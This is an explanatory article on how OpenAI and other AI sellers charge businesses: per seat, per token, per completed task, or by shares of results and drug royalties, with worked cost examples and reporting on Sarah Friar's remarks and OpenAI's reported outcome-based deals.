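# OpenAI's Experiments with Charging Businesses by Results

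## How AI is sold to businesses, and what charging by results means

Companies that sell artificial intelligence to businesses mostly charge for access or for how much the customer uses. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays when the AI achieves a result defined in the contract, and usually pays nothing otherwise. A few customer-support companies already sell AI this way. In September 2026, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was also experimenting with outcome-based pricing.

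### Seats and tokens

Under per-seat pricing, the older method, a business pays a fixed fee for each person who may use the software, however much that person uses it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT this way to companies of up to 200 employees. A standard seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and a premium seat with looser limits costs $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing. The method suited ordinary software because one more user cost the seller almost nothing, but every AI query adds to the seller's computing costs. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, an investor's guide from February 2026, puts gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) at 50–60% for AI companies, against 80–90% for ordinary software.

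Usage-based pricing passes that cost on to the customer. The usual unit is the token, a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. Under its rate card for large customers, OpenAI charges more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads, and it discounts input that the system has stored from earlier requests. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A task in which Astra reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 therefore costs 30 cents plus 10 cents, or 40 cents. Asking the model to reason harder doesn't change these rates but can increase the number of tokens.

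Most sellers mix the two. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes a fixed seat fee for access, with usage charged on top. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) surveyed the public price pages of the 50 AI companies on a Forbes list, with 52 products between them. Of the 29 products with public pricing, 16 were subscriptions with a usage quota. Only one, from the customer-service company Sierra, used outcome pricing. The survey did not cover private contracts, so it would have missed an arrangement like OpenAI's.

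Both methods work less well for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using other software as they go. One agent can do work that used to require many seats, so the customer needs fewer of them. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* uses this as a sales argument against older support-software firms, whose revenue shrinks as their own AI improves. Sierra has an obvious interest in saying so, but those firms do face this conflict. A seller that keeps the flat fee also risks a single seat setting off a huge amount of computing. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a 2026 analysis of coding agents, found their token use highly variable and hard to predict, whereas a typical ChatGPT user stays within a predictable range.

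Token billing leaves the customer, rather than the seller, exposed to that variation. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* cites an extreme case, a developer who ran a hundred agents in parallel and used $1.3 million of OpenAI tokens in thirty days. A more common complaint is that customers also pay for failed attempts, which sometimes use more tokens than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven set-ups for running agents on one software task. The agents that failed had kept working, and the median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

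According to the analysis of coding agents, charging for consumption, such as by the token, will probably stay the most practical option until someone can estimate an agent's costs in advance. Buyers also seem to prefer it. TNW cites a Futurum Group survey in which 43% preferred consumption pricing and 27% preferred outcome pricing.

### Five things a customer can pay for

Suppose a subscriber writes to an internet provider to cancel because the monthly price has gone up. The provider's AI agent looks up the account, explains the increase and offers a cheaper plan, which the subscriber accepts. The provider could pay for the AI's work in that conversation in any of five ways. The seat and token prices below are OpenAI's, and the other figures are invented.

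| What the provider pays for | What triggers the charge | Bill for this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An employee has a seat that month | Nothing extra; the $25 seat fee is due anyway |
| Use | The model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 | 40 cents |
| A completed task | The agent settles the conversation without a human | $1 |
| A business result | The subscriber is still paying 90 days later | $10 |
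| A share of the gain | The provider keeps more subscribers than it would have without the AI | 20% of the extra profit, worked out over many conversations |

In customer support, the completed task is usually a "resolution", a conversation that the AI is judged to have settled without a human. Handing an unfinished conversation to a person is called an "escalation".

A completed task or a business result can easily occur without the other. If the agent had cancelled the subscription, the conversation would have counted as resolved and the $1 would have been due, even though the provider had lost the subscriber. If the agent had given up and a human had then persuaded the subscriber to stay, the provider would have had its business result without the AI completing the task. In recruitment, many successfully screened candidates are never hired. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example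 of a company that might pay one price for each candidate the AI successfully screens and another for each successful hire.

Reports about OpenAI mix pricing by completed task with pricing by business result. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* concerns completed tasks, "like handling customer support interactions". Friar's remark, as reported by the Chinese financial site 中金在线 (*和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价*, 2026), concerned pricing by business results rather than usage alone. The research firm Verdantix, in *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026), refers to "measurable business results" but gives resolving a support ticket as its example. Gupta's outcome category includes a Salesforce fee per conversation, which is a charge for use because, according to TNW, customers owed it whether or not the software had resolved anything. Bessemer Venture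 Partners separates a price per completed task from a price per successful outcome. This distinction matters because a seller of business results takes on much more risk.

A share of the gain is even harder to bill because it requires a baseline, which is the level of sales, cost or time the customer would have expected without the AI. Suppose 1,000 of a company's subscribers ask to cancel in a month, and past experience suggests that 300 would have changed their minds anyway. With the AI agent, 450 stay. If the seller charges $10 for each subscriber who stays, it bills $4,500, two-thirds of it for people the company would have kept anyway. If the seller instead charges 20% of the gain, and each retained subscriber is worth $100 in profit, the 150 additional subscribers are worth $15,000 and the seller bills $3,000.

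The two companies can't tell from any single conversation whether the subscriber was one of the 300 or one of the extra 150. They also have to agree on attribution, meaning how much of the improvement the AI caused. Some of it might be due to the provider's cheaper plan, if that was introduced the same month. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* repeats a concern from an earlier report that it can be hard to tell when savings come from the customer's own efforts.

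A simpler version uses no baseline. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models an AI provider that receives 20% of the value of each verified software fix. The provider earns nothing from attempts that don't produce a working fix, so its income is the number of attempts × the success rate × the value of a fix × 0.20.

### Cost per successful task

A seller of completed tasks has to know what a success costs. If every attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c/p*. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Cost-of-Pass* from the fact that independent attempts take 1/*p* tries on average to produce a success. If an attempt costs 40 cents and works half the time, each success costs 80 cents on average. That average falls to 44 cents at a 90% success rate and rises to $4 at 10%.

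The cost per success for a batch of work can be calculated without assuming that attempts are independent. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how agents use written instructions, divides the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number that succeeded. OpenAI similarly advertises Astra as using fewer tokens, needing fewer retries and costing less per task. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that Friar has told finance chiefs to judge AI by the work it completes.

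The formula alone can favour a bad product. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra, so the same attempt would cost 8 cents. If Astra succeeded half the time, Sol would have a lower cost per success at any success rate above 10%, though few companies would want an agent that fails nearly nine customers in ten.

One missing cost is human review. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, adds about 28 cents to every attempt for 20 seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. With that included, Astra costs $1.36 per success at a 50% success rate, while Sol, the cheaper model per attempt, costs $3.60 at 10% because someone has to check all its failures.

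In customer support, a failed attempt often leads to an escalation instead of another try. If a conversation handled by a person costs $6 and the AI settles half of all conversations at 40 cents an attempt, the average conversation costs $3.40, which is 40 cents plus half of $6. That is well below $6, but also well above the 80 cents the AI costs per success. Spending another $20,000 to connect and tune the agent adds $1 to the cost of each of its first 20,000 successes.

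The formula also treats all tasks as equally hard. Suppose half of a company's tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. One attempt at each gives an overall success rate of 50% and the same 80 cents per success. Repeating every task until it succeeds takes 5.6 attempts on average, or $2.22 per task, nearly all of it spent on the hard half.

Real AI agents are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran each task twenty times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have succeeded all twenty times on about 0.03% of the tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Much of its success came from tasks it could do reliably,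 so a seller paid by the task has good reason to care which tasks the contract covers.

### Who bears the cost of failure

A business that buys seats pays before anyone knows whether the AI will help, and a useless answer wastes its employees' time. The seller bears the computing cost of repeated attempts, up to the plan's limit. A business that buys tokens pays for every attempt. Prepaid credits work much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, self-serve business customers can have used credits reviewed only for a billing correction or unauthorized use, so a poor answer does not qualify.

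Charging for completed tasks moves the cost of failed attempts to the seller. If an attempt costs the seller 40 cents and a resolution earns $1, the seller breaks even at a success rate of 40%. It makes 10 cents per attempt at 50% and 20 cents at 60%, so a seller at 50% would double its profit with a ten-point rise and lose all of it with a ten-point fall. As TNW points out, a seller that is unsure of its success rate has to build the risk into the price. The buyer is in effect buying insurance against failed attempts, and may pay more per success than it would have paid for tokens.

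The buyer still bears some of the risk, because if the AI fails, the buyer has an annoyed subscriber and an employee who must take over. When the fee depends on a business result, the seller also takes on risks it cannot control, such as a competitor's discount or a fault in the buyer's product. If the fee is a share of the gain, the seller's income also depends on the size of the benefit, and the two sides may dispute the baseline used to measure it. The buyer then pays out of money it has already made or saved, but may pay far more than the tokens would have cost if the AI works very well.

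### Who counts

Another weakness of token billing is that the seller counts the tokens, which would be a problem even if no attempt ever failed. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much to a customer who sees only the word.

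One remedy would be to make sellers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible split. The researchers prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a seller can overcharge without finding it. They wrote a simple procedure that splits a few tokens into smaller ones, then reports the higher count if the result still looks plausible and the true count if it doesn't. On 600 prompts to a small Llama model, set to give unusually varied answers, the procedure overcharged by up to 11.2% under the loosest of three plausibility settings and by up to 0.28% under the strictest. The researchers prefer charging by the character, because a word like "Damascus" has eight characters however the seller splits it.

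Outside audits help only if the auditor has independent evidence. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up from the same group, found that an auditor with access to the model could reliably flag a dishonest seller after about 70 queries. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that audits become unreliable when their evidence comes from the seller. This research shows that sellers have a motive and a method for overcharging, but not that OpenAI or any other seller does so.

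A customer that pays by results no longer has to care how the seller splits words into tokens, but it does have to care who counts the successes, and the count can be just as hard to check. In the tests by Li and colleagues, many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the company's records, so they could be mistaken for finished work. Gupta recommends that every outcome on a bill come with evidence the customer can see and the version of the outcome's definition that the seller applied.

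## What OpenAI has offered and said

OpenAI has not published a price for completed work or named a customer that pays one. The evidence that it makes such deals is a news report with one anonymous source and a remark by Friar that Reuters paraphrased. Friar has said much more publicly about the reasoning behind them, arguing since 2024 that the price of AI should reflect what it is worth to the customer.

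### Charging by value

In December 2024, just after OpenAI launched a $200-a-month subscription, Friar gave an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO thinks business users will pay thousands monthly for AI tools*. She did not rule out a $2,000-a-month subscription, which a press report claimed OpenAI had discussed. She also suggested that OpenAI could one day charge businesses based on the value they got from its products, for example from having the equivalent of a paralegal on call. One way to estimate that value was by what the customer would otherwise have spent on hiring people.

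This is a way of choosing a price, which can still be a flat fee. A law firm paying $2,000 a month for an AI paralegal would owe the money even if the paralegal were useless. Friar was still reasoning about price this way in a September 2026 podcast, according to 赵's Chinese summary, *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. She described customers who compare an engineer's $250,000 salary with a $12,000-a-year AI tool that gives them the output of three engineers. The tool would cost less than 2% of three engineers' salaries, but the customer would owe the $12,000 whatever the tool produced.

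Friar (2026) mentioned outcome-based pricing by name in a January post, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She listed it with licensing and IP-based agreements as a future way for OpenAI to share in the value its AI creates. She also claimed that OpenAI already came close to it with its API (application programming interface), which businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. For these businesses, she wrote, "spend grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered".

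OpenAI bills for the API by the token, so a company's bill rises roughly in proportion to the number of conversations the model resolves only if the success rate and the number of tokens per attempt stay the same. Suppose the company spends $4,000 on 10,000 attempts at 40 cents each. At a 50% success rate it gets 5,000 resolutions, and at 80% it gets 8,000 for the same $4,000. If the success rate stays at 50% but the model reasons for longer and uses twice as many tokens, the bill doubles and the company still gets 5,000 resolutions.

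Friar's later advice is hard to reconcile with the claim. In July she told companies to check whether each dollar they spent on AI was producing more as their usage grew. If spending rose in direct proportion to outcomes, a dollar would always buy the same number of outcomes.

### The July 2026 scorecard

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that customers had never brought up cost before but that it was now the second most common concern he heard from them, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Many companies had also seen little return from AI. CIO Dive cites a January PwC study in which 56% of chief executives had seen no significant financial benefit from it, and only 12% had seen both lower costs and higher revenue.

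Friar responded on 17 July with OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), addressed to other finance chiefs. She proposed that they judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar" instead of the price of a token, and broke this measure into four questions.

The first is whether the AI is completing work that matters. Friar advises a company to start with one workflow, define what "done" means, and measure it in the system where the work happens. "Done" might mean a resolved issue for a support team, a code change that passes its tests for engineers, or a contract reviewed accurately and on time for lawyers. Some of these would be much easier to bill for than others. A computer can run the tests, but checking the accuracy of a contract review may take a second lawyer. Friar also mentions time given back to staff and decisions that improved because someone had the right information. A company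 would need a baseline to measure either.

The second question is what each successful task costs. Friar's calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the full cost of the work, including employees' time, human review, retries and rework.
2. Count the tasks that met the required standard.
3. Divide the cost by the count.

This is the cost per successful task, with the human costs included from the start.

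The third question is whether people can depend on the result. Friar sorts results into three grades. A result is "ready to use" if it met the standard as delivered, "needs correction" if it took another attempt or human edits, and "needs escalation" if a person had to finish the work. The table applies these grades to 1,000 support conversations, using invented figures. Each attempt costs 40 cents, each correction takes $2 of an employee's time, and each escalation costs $6.

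| Grade | Conversations | AI cost | Employee cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to use | 600 | $240 | $0 | $240 |
| Needs correction | 250 | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| Needs escalation | 150 | $60 | $900 | $960 |
| All | 1,000 | $400 | $1,400 | $1,800 |

Friar's instructions don't specify whether a corrected result counts as a success. Each success costs $3.00 if only the 600 ready-to-use results count, or $2.12 if the 250 corrected ones count too. A company tracking its own costs can use either definition, as long as it doesn't switch. In a contract that charged $1 for each success, the customer would pay $600 under the first definition and $850 under the second.

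The middle grade is also too broad for a contract, because it covers both a second attempt by the AI and a repair by an employee. A seller that charges only for successes pays for the second attempt itself, but the customer pays for the repair and would reasonably object to also paying the full price.

Friar adds that before an AI starts taking actions, a company should decide which data the AI can see, which systems it can change and when a person must approve its actions. These limits also affect the grades. If company policy requires an employee to approve every refund, the AI can't complete one without a human, even if it does everything right.

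The last question is whether each dollar produces more value as usage grows. Friar suggests following the same workflow over time. A company whose AI completed 5,000 tasks for $10,000 in January and 9,000 for $15,000 in June would have cut its cost per completed task from $2 to $1.67. That would be a real gain if the tasks were equally hard, but the company might have started giving the AI easier ones.

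The scorecard's three-step calculation gives a cost, but despite its name, the scorecard doesn't measure useful intelligence. It counts a password reset and a rescued $10,000 contract as one success each, so the company has to work out for itself what each is worth. Friar also offered no price terms with the scorecard. A customer that followed it while paying by the token would learn what its failed attempts cost but would still have to pay for them.

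### When a more expensive model is cheaper

Friar used the scorecard to argue that the model with the cheapest tokens is often not the cheapest to use. Even for a routine request, she wrote, a more capable model might get the answer right the first time and save on retries and review. The arithmetic is sound, but whether the more capable model is cheaper depends heavily on what a failure costs.

The two current models from the earlier examples, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, cost 40 cents and 8 cents an attempt. If tokens are the only cost and Astra always succeeds, it costs 40 cents per success, and Sol matches it with a success rate of 20%. Adding 28 cents of human review to every attempt raises Astra's cost per success to 68 cents, and Sol then has to succeed 53% of the time to match it. If a person instead takes over every failed conversation at a cost of $6, and nobody reviews the rest,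 Astra is cheaper whenever its success rate is more than about five percentage points higher than Sol's. For example, if Astra succeeds 80% of the time and Sol 70%, the average conversation costs $1.60 with Astra and $1.88 with Sol.

Friar's argument is therefore strong for customer support, where employees have to handle the failures. It is much weaker for work that a computer can check and cheaply retry, such as a code change with good tests, unless the cheaper model fails at the same tasks every time.

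Friar's main evidence doesn't test her argument that a higher price can pay for itself, because the higher-scoring model was also cheaper to run. She cited a benchmark of long engineering tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, scored 72.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 69.9%, with Sol's estimated API cost 36.2% lower. If those costs cover the same set of tasks, Sol cost about 39% less per solved task. A better test would have compared Sol with Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's range. Friar did recommend Luna for fast, high-volume work, and wrote that the choice should depend on the economics of the full task.

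Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* pointed out that the argument also helps OpenAI sell its most expensive models. Executives told Axios that they were increasingly sending everyday tasks to the cheapest model that could do them and keeping the most capable models for the hardest work. Others were trying open-weight models, which companies can run themselves, or software that picks a model for each task. These customers may well be doing the calculation Friar recommends and finding that the most expensive models aren't worth the price for some tasks.

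Under outcome-based pricing, OpenAI would not need to win this argument. The customer would pay the same for a resolved conversation whichever model handled it. OpenAI would choose the model and bear the cost of a bad choice.

### The reported deals

In July, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate IT teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Some of OpenAI's customers may already have had such pricing. On 30 August, The Information reported that "in recent months" OpenAI had started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed tasks such as handling customer support interactions. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge of the matter, according to a Chinese article about it (机器之心Pro, 2026, *OpenAI新付费方式：AI没把活干完，钱就不用付*). OpenAI's spokesperson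 declined to comment.

Customer support is a natural place to begin because its results are much easier to attribute than a result such as higher sales. Even there, OpenAI would have to cover the cost of many failed attempts. 机器之心Pro cites a survey of 8,128 users in which agents completed about three-quarters of the work people gave them. At that success rate and 40 cents an attempt, each completed task would cost 53 cents, before set-up costs.

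Friar gave the report some support about a week later at a Goldman Sachs technology conference in San Francisco. In the Reuters story *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, Hu (2026) paraphrased her as saying that OpenAI was experimenting with pricing based on business outcomes rather than use, as more companies demanded a return on their AI spending. The paraphrase doesn't show how strongly Friar put this or whether "business outcomes" was her phrase. She might have meant the support deals, or a separate experiment with charging for results such as higher sales.

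Friar almost certainly spoke on Tuesday 8 September, which the Goldman Sachs invitation lists as the conference's opening day and which is also the date on Hu's story. Hu wrote that Friar spoke on a Monday, which would be 7 September, but that is probably a slip.

Also on 8 September, OpenAI published a post by Friar (2026), *The Work Now Within Reach*. "For customers, the result that matters is the completed task," she wrote. She listed advertising, subscriptions and usage-based offerings as ways OpenAI earns money, but did not mention payment by results. This fits an experiment with a few large customers better than a general change in how OpenAI charges.

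### Customers who preferred tokens

OpenAI had apparently also considered a general change, which Altman discussed on 29 October with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on Collison's podcast. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation, OpenAI had planned to stop charging by the token for its next model and instead quote one total price per task. Customers objected strongly to a "black box" price and preferred to pay by the token, even if padded token counts made that more expensive. Altman dislikes the token as a unit of price. The podcast's own page, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), titles the last part of the conversation "Token pricing is fake".

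A total price for each task is not necessarily outcome-based pricing, because the customer might owe it for failed tasks too. In that case, it would protect the customer only from the cost of an agent running for hours.

The customers' objection is still understandable. A company that pays by the token can compare OpenAI's rates with a competitor's and cut its bill by writing shorter instructions or switching to a cheaper model. With a price per task, it would see only the total, and any savings from a more efficient model would go to OpenAI unless OpenAI chose to lower the price. The company could be just as suspicious of a price per successful task, though it would at least know what it had received for its money if it trusted the count of successes.

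The story of the abandoned plan is compatible with the August report. OpenAI reportedly gave some large customers an extra pricing option, whereas the plan would have ended token pricing for everyone who used the new model. Customers with the option can choose it for insurance against failure or keep paying by the token for a transparent bill.

In the same conversation Altman mentioned a simpler way to control costs, a spending limit. Collison had doubted that anyone could tell an agent to do a job well and spend no more than $10,000. Altman replied that they could, and that the agent would understand the limit and keep to it. If that works reliably, customers who pay by the token are protected from an enormous bill, though they could still spend the whole $10,000 and get nothing useful.

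OpenAI has not regularly promoted payment by results in public since then. At an event in San Francisco around the start of December, Friar said that investors' two main concerns were trust and how OpenAI would make money. On making money, 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026) describes her talking about earning revenue from free users and promoting the company's advertising platform.

### The missing terms

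Without the terms of the reported deals, readers can't tell how much risk OpenAI has taken on. Knowing who the customers are would help, because an internet provider and a bank send an AI very different questions. Knowing the price would also help, because in the earlier example, raising it from $1 to $3 per completed conversation would lower the break-even success rate from 40% to about 13%.

The definition of success matters as much as the price. A loose definition, such as any chat that doesn't reach a human, would count a task as completed even when the subscriber gives up or believes a wrong answer. Someone also has to apply the definition to thousands of conversations a day. If OpenAI's software does this, the customer needs a way to check it. If the customer's staff do it, OpenAI has to trust them even though their employer pays less whenever they record a failure.

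It is also unclear who pays for setting up the system. If OpenAI sends engineers to tune the AI and connect it to a customer's records, it could charge for their work separately or recover the cost through the price of each success. If it chose the latter and the project failed, OpenAI would lose the cost of that work as well as the computing costs. To limit that risk, it might insist on a long contract or accept only customers whose records were already in good order.

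Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, is now partly responsible for these decisions. *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Rajic, formerly president of the security company Wiz, took the job this summer after Denise Dresser left within a year of starting it. If the deals did begin months before the end of August, Rajic probably inherited them.

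A minimum fee could undo much of the promise that customers pay only when the AI works. Under a hypothetical contract, a customer pays $1 per completed conversation, with a minimum of $50,000 a month. If the customer sends 60,000 conversations in a month and the AI completes 40% of them, or 24,000, the customer pays the minimum, which comes to $2.08 per completed conversation. Its bill would stay the same until the success rate passed 83%. OpenAI's computing costs would be $24,000, so it would earn $26,000 above those costs even though the AI failed in most conversations.

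## OpenAI's idea of sharing in customers' discoveries

In the customer-support deals that The Information reported in August, businesses pay OpenAI for tasks an AI can finish in minutes. In January 2026, Friar had raised the far more ambitious possibility of OpenAI earning money for years from a discovery its models had helped a customer make. OpenAI has not announced any such deal. Drug companies pay some research partners this way, but most drug companies would probably find it much cheaper to buy OpenAI's tokens.

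### What Friar suggested

In her January post, Friar listed licensing and agreements based on intellectual property (IP), such as patents, alongside outcome-based pricing. She had them in mind for "scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems, and financial modeling", where OpenAI would "share in the value created".

She gave an example the next day in the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026). OpenAI might license its technology to a drug company and, if the resulting drug sold well, receive a portion of all its sales. Friar described this as a longer-term idea that would align OpenAI's interests with the customer's. According to The Information, she suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered".

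These would be quite different contracts. A portion of sales is a royalty, which the drug company owes even if it loses money on the drug. A licence to the drug might let OpenAI sell it or let another company sell it. The Information described the idea as a profit-sharing stake, which would pay nothing until the drug had covered its costs. Friar may not have had a particular one of these in mind.

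A drug is a convenient example because it usually has its own patents and sales figures. Before OpenAI could charge for a share of the savings on a power grid, or of the gains from a better financial model, it would have to agree with the customer on a baseline for measuring them.

### "A cut of customers' discoveries"

The Information's headline was "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries", although Friar had only floated the idea. The story spread quickly. Hospitality.today's *OpenAI plans to take a cut of customers' AI-aided discoveries* (2026) warned hoteliers that AI companies might one day want a share of their bookings. In a Hacker News thread, *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*, one commenter compared OpenAI to a book publisher asking for a share of its readers' income.

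Kevin Weil of OpenAI then clarified Friar's remarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said large organizations had expressed interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships, and that OpenAI was open to them, but "that's not something we're doing today". OpenAI would negotiate any future agreement with a particular company, and individual users would not be affected.

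Weil's clarification should have reassured a scientist with a ChatGPT subscription, but OpenAI had not dropped the idea. On 3 February Altman told a Cisco conference that OpenAI could cover a drug company's AI costs and then "get some royalty", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reports that Altman was thinking of research too expensive for customers to pay for alone. In those cases, he said, "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor".

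The question came up again in April, when OpenAI announced a partnership with the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* mentioned Friar's licensing idea, but neither company answered the outlet's request for comment.

Under its public terms, OpenAI charges ordinary token prices for its own drug-discovery model, GPT-Rosalind. These prices took effect on 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Rosalind at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, 50% more than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rate card for large customers lists promotional prices of $10 and $50 until at least the end of December. A private contract could still include a royalty, but a drug company that passes OpenAI's safety review doesn't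 need one to use the model.

### How drug partnerships pay for results

Drug companies often buy research from smaller firms with a mix of fixed and conditional payments. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI失速、Anthropic破发，钱却疯狂涌入AI制药*, outlines a deal from around the start of December. METiS, a Chinese AI drug company, agreed to work with the American drugmaker Biogen on lipid nanoparticles, microscopic fat particles that carry a drug into cells.

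| Payment | When the drug company usually owes it | METiS–Biogen deal |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront and research payments | On signing, or as the research is done | Up to slightly more than $10 million over three years |
| Milestone payments | When a drug reaches an agreed stage, such as its first human trial or approval | About $500 million in total |
| Royalty | For as long as the contract requires, once the drug is on sale | A share of sales, at an unpublished rate |

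The early payments fund research that may produce nothing. The partner receives milestone payments as a drug advances, long before it earns anything. The royalty comes last and has no fixed limit, so it could eventually be worth more than everything else in the contract.

Excluding the royalty, about 98% of the money in the METiS deal depends on milestones, which is typical of the industry. 陈 reports that AI drug deals worldwide had a headline value of more than $50 billion in the first half of 2026, of which only $1.8 billion was due upfront. The full amount would be due only if every drug succeeded, and most of it will never be paid.

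A company that depends on such payments can have very uneven income. Revenue at Insilico Medicine, another AI drug company, fell by 34.5% in 2025 and then grew by 287.2% in the first half of 2026, largely because of when big payments fell due. Shares in Recursion, an older company whose contracts promised large payments for successful drugs, have fallen by more than 90% from their peak. No regulator has yet approved a drug discovered by AI, so nobody knows how well royalties on such drugs will pay.

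### What a royalty would be worth

Suppose OpenAI negotiated a 3% royalty on a drug that would have sales of $1 billion a year if regulators approved it. If approved, the drug would earn OpenAI $30 million a year. With a 10% chance of approval, the royalty's expected value would be $3 million a year, before allowing for delay.

The 10% is generous for a project at the discovery stage. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026), under 10% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Many candidates fail before trials begin.

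Delay reduces the value much further. OpenAI estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from the discovery of a target, usually a molecule in the body that the drug acts on, to approval in the United States. If the first payment came after 12 years and OpenAI wanted a 10% annual return, that first $3 million would be worth about $960,000 today, and ten such yearly payments, starting then, would be worth about $6.5 million.

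That is still a lot of money compared with a token bill. At the standard price, a research project using GPT-6 Rosalind would cost $450,000 if it used 20 billion input tokens ($300,000) and 2 billion output tokens ($150,000). A royalty with the same expected value would be about 0.2%. A drug company that could afford the tokens would therefore be foolish to offer 3% instead, unless OpenAI added something else to the deal.

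Reed Albergotti made a similar point in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (2026), jokingly comparing the proposal to offering Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for royalties on his next book. The comparison understates what the AI does, since Word doesn't suggest plots, but it works better as a point about price because King can easily afford Word.

Albergotti's more serious objection is that discovery isn't what holds medicine back. AI-designed drugs generally do better than others in phase 1 trials, which test safety, but Albergotti argues that they are no more likely to win approval. Trials also keep getting more expensive. OpenAI contends that better early research leads to better targets and experiments later. That may be right, but a drug company has little reason to pay royalties for it until more AI-designed drugs have finished their trials.

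### How much the model contributed

METiS supplies a particle that Biogen can identify in the finished drug, but a general model like OpenAI's might summarize papers, suggest a target, write analysis code and help plan an experiment, while the customer's scientists and other software do the rest.

OpenAI has evidence that its model can make a real contribution. It worked with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics to test GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th at designing new sequences. But prediction and design are two steps in a process that takes more than a decade, and using the best of ten attempts requires a way to identify it.

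Drug companies also use more than one model. Novo Nordisk, OpenAI's partner since April, announced in September that it would use Anthropic's Claude Science too, as Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both worked on a successful drug, each company could plausibly claim that its model made the decisive suggestion.

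A fixed royalty avoids that argument, because the two sides agree on the rate before the work starts. They would still have to decide which drugs it covers. If it covered only molecules that the model proposed, the customer could avoid paying by changing a molecule slightly. If it covered every project in which an employee had used the model, OpenAI could have a claim on nearly everything the customer developed.

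The customer would also want to know whether the model was worth the royalty. Compared with a free model, and ignoring the cost of making the drug, a 3% royalty pays for itself if OpenAI's model raises the chance of approval from 10% to just over 10.3%. An improvement that small is quite plausible, but confirming it statistically would take more than 100,000 drugs developed with each model, so the customer would have to take OpenAI's contribution largely on trust.

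### Ownership and alternatives

Under OpenAI's terms, customers' work still belongs to them "for now", as City AM put it in *OpenAI's real IP play*. So OpenAI has no automatic claim on a drug that a customer used ChatGPT to help find. The customer could agree to pay a royalty and still own the patent, but OpenAI would have to negotiate that in advance. This fits Weil's description of individual agreements with large companies.

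Such a contract would have to cover data as well as money. *Forces of Law 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, advises drug companies to specify what a model's owner may keep or learn from their data. These terms would matter more if OpenAI earned royalties. If it earned a royalty on one company's obesity drug, a competitor might hesitate to give OpenAI's models its unpublished results.

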